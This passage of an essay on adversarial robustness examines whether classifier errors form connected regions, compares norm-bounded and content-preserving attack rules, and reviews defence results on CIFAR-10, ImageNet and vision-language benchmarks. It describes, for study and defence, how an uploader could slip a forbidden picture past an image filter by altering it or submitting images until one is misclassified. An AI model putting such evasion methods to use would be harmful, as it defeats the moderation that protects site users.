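It is less clear whether 5.54 is comparable to the distance between unrelated images. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the distance from each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to the nearest image of another class. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) lists what appear to be the distances between the closest two training images from each pair of classes and between the farthest two in each class. The table also includes a rough estimate of the distance between two random photographs, which assumes that each coordinate has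 a standard deviation of about 0.25 across CIFAR-10.

| CIFAR-10 | l2 distance |
|---|---|
| Largest change within the 8/255 limit | 1.74 |
| Closest images of two classes | 2.83 to 6.96, average 5.06 |
| Brightening by 0.1 | 5.54 |
| An image and its nearest neighbour of another class | 3.61 to 18.57 |
| Two random photographs (estimate) | about 20 |
| Farthest images of one class | 46 to 52 |

Brightening a picture by 0.1 moves it slightly farther than the average gap between the closest images of two classes, but only about a quarter of the distance between two random photographs. Moving it the full distance would take a shift of about 0.35 in every coordinate. A dark photograph would stay recognisable after that shift, but a bright one would wash out. The altered panda is therefore better evidence for the first premise than this arithmetic, although it is only one image. It kept its content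 despite being farther from the original than an unrelated photograph is.

The comparison also depends on how we measure distance. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that the smallest l-infinity distance between two differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images is 0.212. A shift of 0.1 is less than half of this, so a classifier could in principle ignore every change of up to 0.1 per coordinate and still label all those images correctly. But the norm limit is still inadequate, because other harmless changes are much larger in l-infinity. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a rose hip that remains recognisable after noise, motion blur or a change in colour saturation, each with an l-infinity size of 240/255, while a fourth change of the same size turns it into a picture of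 something else.

### Whether the connection matters

Let A(x) be the set of images that an attacker may make from an image x, and let E be the error set. The classifier is safe at x if A(x) and E have no point in common. Under a norm limit, A(x) is a ball or box around x. Under the content-preserving rule, it contains every version of x that still shows the same thing. In both cases, safety depends only on whether the two sets overlap, so it makes no difference whether E is connected.

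If the altered panda sat in a small pocket of errors, cut off from every natural error, an uploader who found it would get past the filter just as easily. Now suppose that the two "elephant" errors are connected, but only through images that blend two photographs and that no uploader would want to post. Correcting the classifier's answers on those blends would break the connection but would not stop any attacks.

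A defender cannot use distance alone to decide which errors to remove either. A ball around the original panda image that is large enough to contain the altered one also contains the natural error, which is an unrelated photograph. If the classifier labelled everything in that ball "panda", it would still get that photograph wrong. Gilmer and colleagues found the same problem with handwritten digits. Changing only the background left the digits legible but moved the images so far that a ball large enough to contain the changed image would also have contained images of other digits.

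Risse and colleagues point out that a classifier has to trade accuracy for robustness once the allowed perturbation is large enough to turn an image of one class into an image of another. Dai and Gifford proved a stronger limit on robustness for random images, most of which look like static. As images get larger, the distance from almost any image in a class to the nearest image outside it becomes vanishingly small compared with the distance between two random images.

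Many errors at large distances would also be useless to an attacker. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) measures attacks on CIFAR-10 networks by l1 distance, the sum of the changes in all coordinates. A truck was still clearly a truck at a distance of 10, but another image was unrecognisable at 1,000, and the experimenters counted such results as failed attacks. Brightening a dark photograph by a third in every coordinate also gives an l1 distance of about 1,000, but the picture stays easy to recognise. Paiton and colleagues found a horse that was still clearly identifiable at an l2 distance of 1.2, and they likewise conclude that the direction of a change matters as much as its length.

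### What a connection could still add

Connected errors might be harder to repair. If errors were a few isolated points, a defender could correct each one as it turned up. In a large region, correcting one error and its surroundings leaves many others nearby. For example, if the errors fill a ball in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional input space, a defender could correct everything from the centre out to 99% of the radius and still fix only about 4 parts in 100 trillion of the ball's volume, because volume grows with the 3,072nd power of the radius.

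But this difficulty comes from the region's size, and a large region is just as hard to correct when it is isolated from other errors. Two tiny pockets of error joined by a narrow path form a connected region, but they would be easy to correct. A defender could even separate the natural errors from the adversarial ones with a thin layer of correctly classified inputs, and almost every attack would still work.

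A connection could also help an attacker search. An attacker who sees only the predicted label could start from an image the filter accepts and move step by step towards the forbidden picture, undoing any step the filter rejects. The blind-spot search from a goose to a terrier worked similarly, although it used the network's gradients and started from a real goose. This kind of search needs a connected decision region, and it works whether or not the starting image is an error.

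Many attacks do not need errors to be connected. PGD, for example, moves through correctly labelled inputs until it reaches an error. An attacker can also submit unrelated images one after another, since queries need not follow a continuous path.

### Covering only the changes that keep the content

A defender can accept that harmless changes may be large and still reject the strong reading, by covering only the images in A(x). This set is hard to describe in a form a computer can use. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaces pixel distance with an estimate, computed by neural networks, of how different two images look to people. It aims to cover every change people cannot see, which would include a one-pixel shift but not a scribbled background. Muthukumar and colleagues add that attackers can fool these estimates too.

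Muthukumar and colleagues propose a score based on direction. They call a direction u unsafe if moving far enough along it from the image x changes the true label. The score of a change δ is the largest value, over all unsafe directions, of

max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u),

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far the change moves along u, and g(x, u) is how far one can go along u before the true label changes. If the label changes at a distance of 5, a change of length 5 straight along u scores 1, while one at right angles to u scores 0 for that direction. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically moves an image by only about 0.1 along any single direction, however far it moves the image in total, so it scores about 0.02 there.

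Nobody knows the true boundaries for photographs, so the practical version takes the unsafe directions from training images of other classes. This could miss some harmful changes, because a picture can start to resemble a dog without moving far towards any particular photograph of a dog. Still, the score distinguishes a large harmless change from an equally large harmful one, which no limit on a norm can do.

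Gilmer and colleagues suggest a test for defences that is easier to run. Researchers could collect families of changes that people agree are harmless, train the classifier on some of them, and test it on the rest. Failing would show that the classifier does not resist a determined attacker, but passing would not prove that it does.

### Declining to answer

A classifier could also decline to label doubtful images. If it gave no label to static and double exposures, these inputs would no longer count as errors, and many paths between errors would disappear. But the uploader's picture would still get through if the classifier confidently gave it a harmless label. Declining only when confidence is low would not reliably prevent this, since Ford and colleagues found 99% confidence in a wrong label only a short distance beyond the boundary.

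When the classifier declines to label a picture, a website could hold it for human review, which would stop more harmful uploads but also delay innocent ones. Gilmer and colleagues note that the rest of the system can provide protection even when the classifier fails. Users can report pictures that got past the filter, and the site can ban an account after its first forbidden upload, which leaves an attacker few chances for trial and error. On this view, a defence doesn't have to remove all errors at any distance, as long as attackers cannot benefit from those that remain.

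### Attackers who use natural errors

Some attackers can submit ordinary, unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. This takes 20 attempts on average at an error rate of 5%, like that of the CIFAR-10 network Ford and colleagues used, and about four at their ImageNet network's error rate of 24.1%. A defence that makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images therefore makes this attack easier.

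The attack suits someone who wants to post any objectionable picture and has thousands to choose from. An uploader with one particular picture succeeds this way only if the filter happens to misclassify it. Natural errors are therefore a security problem by themselves under rules that let attackers choose their starting image. Under the content-preserving rule, a natural error on someone else's photograph does not help the uploader, even if a path of errors connects it to an altered version of the uploader's picture.

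Other attackers may not exploit the classifier's weaknesses at all. Researchers often justified work on small changes with the example of a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that knocking the sign over is easier, and that a safe car must cope with missing signs anyway.

### What "robustness" should mean

Behind these objections lies a disagreement about what researchers should measure. Ford and colleagues defined two quantities. Let p be the distribution of ordinary images, q the distribution of corrupted ones, and d(x, E) the distance from x to the nearest error:

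- **Corruption robustness:** the probability that an image drawn from q is not in E.
- **Adversarial robustness:** the probability that an image drawn from p has d(x, E) > ε.

Neither quantity depends on whether the errors are connected. Ford and colleagues recommended that researchers who propose defences report both, partly because corruption robustness is much easier to measure. They also argued that errors on corrupted images already show that a model is not secure, and that no model will withstand the worst case until it makes no errors on average-case corruptions.

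A classifier that fails on noisy copies of an input is vulnerable if the attacker may make any content-preserving change, because adding noise is such a change. If it fails on 0.1% of noisy copies, an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts on average to find an error. The same conclusion does not follow when a norm limits the size of the change. Noisy copies made with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically lie well outside the usual limit, so a classifier could fail on them often and still make no errors within the limit.

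*Motivating the Rules of the Game* argues in its main text that a classifier with errors in a larger part of the space open to the attacker should be easier to attack. Elsewhere in the paper, Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, objects that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant and that how easily an attacker can find and reuse them matters more. FGSM, the one-step attack, produces a single point for each image. These points have no volume, but most undefended networks misclassify them. The objection also applies to whether errors are connected, since an isolated error that an attacker can find in one step is more dangerous than a large connected region that no attacker can reach.

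Goodfellow's alternative was to estimate how often attacks will occur. If a share a of all inputs comes from attackers, the overall error rate is

(1 − a) × (error rate on ordinary inputs) + a × (error rate under attack).

For one defence, adversarial logit pairing, this total was lower than for an undefended network only if attacks of the assumed type made up at least 7.1% of inputs. This calculation is useful when the defender can predict the attacks, but a new kind of attack can change both the share of attacks and the error rate.

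The dispute continued in 2019, when critics of the norm limit argued that it had little to do with security and that researchers should study all the ways unfamiliar images make networks fail. Defenders of work on small changes agreed that networks must also withstand a much wider range of changes. But they considered small changes the right tool for their own aim, which was to show that networks rely on patterns people cannot see.

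A norm limit is also practical because it lets researchers assume that a slightly altered image keeps its label, so nobody has to check. A forum post, *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, suggests that such attacks became popular partly because one short equation defines them. At the distances in Ford and colleagues' conclusion, researchers can no longer assume that the label stays the same, and somebody has to check what each image shows.

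Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe resistance to norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and say that even this narrower problem remains largely unsolved. This seems a fair way to settle much of the dispute. A classifier fooled by a tiny change that preserves the content is also not robust in the broader sense, but withstanding tiny changes is little evidence that it will withstand large ones.

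Rando and colleagues add that researchers who study language models now almost always let attackers submit any input, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt. Researchers cannot simply apply that rule to image classifiers, because the correct label depends on the image. Replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog changes the correct label, so it isn't an attack on the classifier.

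## How defences perform against changes that keep the content

Most defences try to remove errors within a small ball around each image, for example by making the network resist every change of up to 8/255 per coordinate. According to the 2019 conclusion, this should leave errors farther away in place, including errors on altered images whose content is unchanged. Tests since 2018 have mostly confirmed this, although training against small changes also removes some distant errors and creates others.

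### What a local repair does to a large region

Suppose the errors near an image fill a half-space whose edge is 0.1 away, and a defence corrects every input within 0.5 of the image. This cuts a shallow notch into the half-space, but the errors beyond 0.5 remain, and they are still connected because a path can go around the notch. If the errors had instead been thousands of separate pockets, the ones beyond 0.5 would also have remained. Finding distant errors after such a repair therefore supports the premise that classifiers fail on images that harmless changes have moved far from the original, but it doesn't show whether those errors are connected.

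Besides removing errors inside the ball, real training changes the network's weights, which affect its answers everywhere. We therefore need experiments to find out what happens to errors outside the ball.

### Digits with a changed background

Gilmer and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2018, on the network that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained on MNIST. It was then the leading defence on that dataset, and many researchers had failed to break it within its limit of 0.3 per pixel. Gilmer and colleagues removed that limit but let an attack change only the background, which they defined as every pixel more than two steps away from a bright stroke. The digits stayed legible, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%.

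A cruder test was to draw a straight line across the digit in a random direction, which required no knowledge of the network. It took a median of six tries to produce an error, or about an 11% chance per line if every line was equally likely to work.

Both results support the premise about large changes, and they come from a dataset where resistance to small changes was closest to solved. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that better defences within the norm limit were unlikely to stop the background attack. They recorded only whether an error occurred, so the test provides no evidence about how the errors connect.

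Results were more mixed when Ford and colleagues tested the same network on random changes instead of chosen ones. It was more accurate than an ordinary network when they randomly shifted the positions of pixels (93.2% against 89.5%), but less accurate when they added noise confined to the 100 directions in which digits vary most (47.1% against 63.3%).

### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and one trained on images with Gaussian noise of up to 0.1. They used a benchmark of common corruptions, each at five levels of severity. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels except where marked "severest".

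| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3 | 82.1 | 74.2 |
| Defocus blur | 85.5 | 83.5 | 80.0 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | 71.6 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Fog, severest | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
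| Contrast, severest | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 |
| All corruptions | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

Adversarial training helped greatly with noise and glass blur and somewhat with Gaussian blur, but slightly hurt performance on defocus and motion blur. The gains count against a strict reading of the prediction. Noise with a standard deviation of only 0.04 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.2 in l2, more than the 1.74 that the usual limit allows, so training against small changes evidently removed some errors beyond that limit.

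Adversarial training did worse on fog and contrast than predicted, because it added errors as well as leaving distant ones in place. On the most severe contrast change, the error rate was 14.3% without adversarial training and 44.7% with it. Part of this gap reflects lower accuracy in general, since the adversarially trained network was already 8 percentage points behind on the mildest contrast change, but the gap grew to 30 points on the most severe one.

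A likely explanation is that reducing contrast makes the differences within a picture faint, and training has made these networks less sensitive to faint differences. If a picture's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2, cutting the contrast to a fifth moves the picture about 8.9 in l2, five times the usual limit, and leaves its strokes and edges only a fifth as strong. The network trained on noise was even less sensitive to faint differences, and its accuracy on the severest contrast change was only 19.4%, not far above the 10% it would get by guessing.

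### Repairs that do not carry over to new images

Training on noise can also fail against the same noise on new images. With a standard deviation of 0.15, a network reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. At 0.25, the gap was wider, with 99.4% in training and 62.2% in testing. Ford and colleagues drew fresh noise every time the network saw an image, so it had learned to handle noise around the training images rather than memorising particular noisy copies. This ability only partly carried over to the test images.

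The remaining errors were spread across many images. For a network trained and tested with noise of standard deviation 0.1, about 40% of test images still had an error rate of at least 0.1% under noise. The half-space relation would put an error within a distance of about 0.31 from each of those images.

Compression also caused errors, though nobody had designed it to fool a network. An ImageNet network trained on noisy images classified 57% of images correctly under the benchmark's most severe Gaussian noise. Accuracy fell to 10% when Ford and colleagues used copies of the noisy images that the benchmark's creators had saved as JPEG files, although the two versions are hard to tell apart. In one case the label changed from "space shuttle", with 99% confidence, to "submarine".

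Some defences did not remove even the errors within a small distance of the original image. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that process each picture before classifying it, for example by compressing, denoising or randomly resizing it. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Other researchers had already shown that these defences only made errors harder for an attack to find. These failures are not evidence for or against the 2019 conclusion, because the defences had not removed the nearby errors, so nobody could measure how removing them affects errors farther away.

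### When the content changes and the label stays

A network can also fail by giving the same answer after someone alters an input in a way that changes its true label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) call such an altered input an invariance-based adversarial example in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Only the error-region definition counts it as an error.

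A defence that makes a network give one answer throughout a ball around each input can create errors if the ball crosses a true class boundary, because that answer is then wrong for part of the ball. Jacobsen and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball next to two altered versions. One is at an l2 distance of 24.3 from the original and looks the same. The other is closer, at 23.2, but the tennis ball is gone and a strawberry remains.

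To measure the problem, they altered 100 MNIST digits by moving each one towards a similar-looking digit of another class. They limited either the number of pixels that changed (the l0 measure) or the change to each pixel (at most 0.3). They asked 40 people to label the results. People saw a different digit in 55 of the l0 images and in 21 of the others. The table shows how often, in percent, each network agreed with people's new label.

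| Network | l0 images (55) | Images within 0.3 per pixel (21) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54 | 0 |
| Sparse (an l0 defence) | 38 | 0 |
| ABS | 58 | 0 |
| Binary ABS | 47 | 0 |
| Adversarially trained, l-infinity | 56 | 0 |
| Adversarially trained, l2 | 27 | 5 |

Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that networks trained to resist norm-bounded changes make more of these errors than undefended ones, but they state this more strongly than their evidence supports. The sparse defence did worse than the ordinary network by only about nine images, and two other defended networks did slightly better than it did. The images within 0.3 per pixel cannot show any harm from defences, because the ordinary network got all of them wrong too. The argument about balls that cross a true boundary is sound, but it is uncertain how often defences cause such errors.

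These errors limit what any norm-based repair can achieve. They lie inside the ball that the defence was supposed to clear of errors, and a wider ball would contain more of them. The problem also occurs outside MNIST. Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked CIFAR-10 images, within 8/255 of the originals, that people agreed had changed class.

Jacobsen and colleagues also returned to the concentric spheres task with a classifier that ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. This classifier makes mistakes only on the outer sphere, at points where the other 490 coordinates are unusually small. An attacker can reach such a point from elsewhere on the outer sphere, which changes the prediction but not the true label, or from the inner sphere, which changes the true label but not the prediction.

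In this toy problem, both types of error lie in the same connected region. Each point in the region has 490 coordinates inside a ball and 10 on the surface of a smaller sphere, and a continuous path within the region joins any two points. Jacobsen and colleagues do not point this out, but it follows from their formula.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that stay within a norm limit. It also tests some networks on common corruptions. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 of its networks with ordinary ones:

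| Dataset and limit | Networks | Mean accuracy, clean (%) | Mean accuracy, attacked (%) | Best ordinary network, clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 91.0 |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the first row correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked ones. The defence is therefore incomplete even against small changes, since attacks that change images by at most 8/255 raise the network's error rate by about 18 percentage points. All the networks in that row date from 2024 or earlier.

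The repaired network also makes more natural errors. It gets 6.4% of unaltered test images wrong, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary network. This comparison is not quite fair, because the two networks differ in design as well as training. When Bunzel matched designs as closely as possible, the 8/255 networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

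AutoAttack searches only inside the ball, so these figures do not directly test the 2019 conclusion. Salvatore and colleagues found that, outside the ball, even the most robust networks confidently label sets of images that have far more dimensions than the set of real photographs.

### Robust networks on unfamiliar images

*Auto-ART* (2026) describes a program that tests ten of the CIFAR-10 networks under l-infinity, l2 and l1 limits, because a network can pass under one norm and fail under another. All three norms still measure the size of a change, so many changes that keep the content would remain untested.

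Human judgements can be used to test defences without relying on any norm. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, the best of which reached 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two of the networks confidently assigned different labels, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

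Each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority choice of other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The two networks used to make each picture always choose opposite labels, so exactly one of them agrees with any given answer, and the average across the four networks has to be 50%. Agreement near 50% therefore shows only that no network matched participants much more often than the others. Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer measure. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

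This supports the prediction that errors remain far from the images a defence protects. Many of these errors would also count under the stricter convention that excludes static, since people mostly agreed on what the pictures showed, at least when choosing between only two labels. But the pictures were made from scratch rather than by altering photographs, so an attacker who has to preserve a particular picture could not use them. Reznik and colleagues did not look for paths between these pictures either.

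The errors that survive adversarial training may also differ in kind from those of ordinary networks. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of 36 networks, adversarial images made against adversarially trained networks fool other networks more often than images made against ordinary networks. Collins and colleagues found that naturally misclassified images also tend to fool several networks at once. The surviving adversarial errors therefore resemble natural errors in this one respect, but two images can both fool many networks without being close or connected in input space.

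### Defences built on generative models

A defence can use a generative model instead of a norm to describe which changes or images are realistic. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training networks against changes that a model of the data produces, rather than all changes below a set size. This fits the content-preserving rule better because a modelled change can be large. But it protects only against changes the model covers, which may not include a scribbled background.

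Analysis by synthesis (ABS) has a generative model for each digit and chooses the digit whose model best reproduces the image. In the study by Jacobsen and colleagues, ABS scored 58% on the l0 images, the best of the six networks, but failed on all 21 of the other images. Despite its generative models, it missed changes that people noticed.

Other defences use a generative model to clean up, or purify, a picture before an ordinary network classifies it. If the purifier erases the scribbles an uploader has added to a picture, the network receives something close to the original, but if it leaves them in as part of the scene, the picture can remain far from the original and still be misclassified.

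Purification could also break connections between errors, but it could not create them. Suppose the purifier is a continuous function that always preserves the content. It then maps any path of errors in the original input space to a path of errors among the purified pictures. So if no such path connects two purified errors, no path of errors connects the inputs they came from. However, two inputs can be disconnected even when their purified versions are connected. This follows from the definitions, but it does not cover purifiers that add random noise, because they do not meet the conditions.

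A detector like the one Vrabel and colleagues built from loss barriers is designed to recognise errors rather than remove them.

### Vision-language models on easy questions

Models that combine images and text now do much of the work researchers once gave to image classifiers, but they still fail on simple pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 groups of four closely related questions, more than half of which include an image. One question asks how many coffee mugs have no steam rising from them. For each group, at least three of four people had answered the original question correctly.

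The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also counted how many groups of four questions each model solved, where solving a group meant answering every question in it correctly four times. The five models solved 85.8% of groups on average, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 92.4%. Across all 18 models, about 73% of wrong answers came from mistakes in visual perception.

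The benchmark therefore measures errors on close variants of questions that people find easy. Unlike the changes in earlier sections, these variants can alter the correct answer. Kelly and colleagues also kept a variant only if at least one model from a test panel had failed it, so the error rates do not describe easy questions in general.

Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had only one failed question. Failing one question in a group only weakly predicted failing another. Gemini 4 Carbon solved 80.5% of the groups, compared with the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four questions in a group had been independent. But different models often failed the same question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

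The benchmark shows that the best current models still make errors near easy questions, even without an attack. It does not show whether these isolated failures are small pockets of errors surrounded by correct answers, because two related questions can be far apart in pixels and nobody tested the images or wordings between them. It also involves no local repair, so it does not test the 2019 prediction.

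Attacks on such models would address the original question more directly. CLIP's confident regions spread through nearly all the dimensions of its input space, which gives some reason to expect such attacks to work.

### Connected components before and after training

None of these experiments counts the components of the error set, and no published study seems to track them through training. One of the nearest substitutes, *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, measures the distance from images to the boundary instead. It reports that this distance is nearly twice as large for MNIST images after adversarial training as after ordinary training. An error region can move away like this without splitting or merging.

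Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the decision boundary. *Adversarial training may be a double-edged sword* (2021) argues that this helps attackers who see only the predicted label, because a flat boundary is easier to map from a few predictions. A flatter boundary would also make the errors near an image look more like a half-space, which is connected. But flatness near one image does not show whether the errors around different images are connected to each other.

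The most relevant evidence on paths comes from Balasubramanian and colleagues' work on blind spots. After adversarial training, the lines from a goose image towards a terrier image still kept the label "goose" with high confidence but ended farther from the terrier. Training therefore seems to have made the "goose" region extend less far towards the terrier without disconnecting it. However, these lines start at a real goose image, so they include correctly classified points as well as errors.

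Li and colleagues proposed that adversarial errors lie on bridges between distant images of one class. They suggest that future work should free networks from the need to keep each class in one connected region. This would directly test whether the connections matter for defence. If networks became more robust, the bridges were probably part of the problem.

A simpler study could use existing networks. It would pair many natural errors with adversarial ones from an ordinary network, search for paths of wrong answers between the two images in each pair, and repeat this with an adversarially trained network of the same design. The two networks would make different errors, so the study would have to compare the share of pairs that are connected in each. People would also need to check the images along the paths, because the two images in a pair can show different things.
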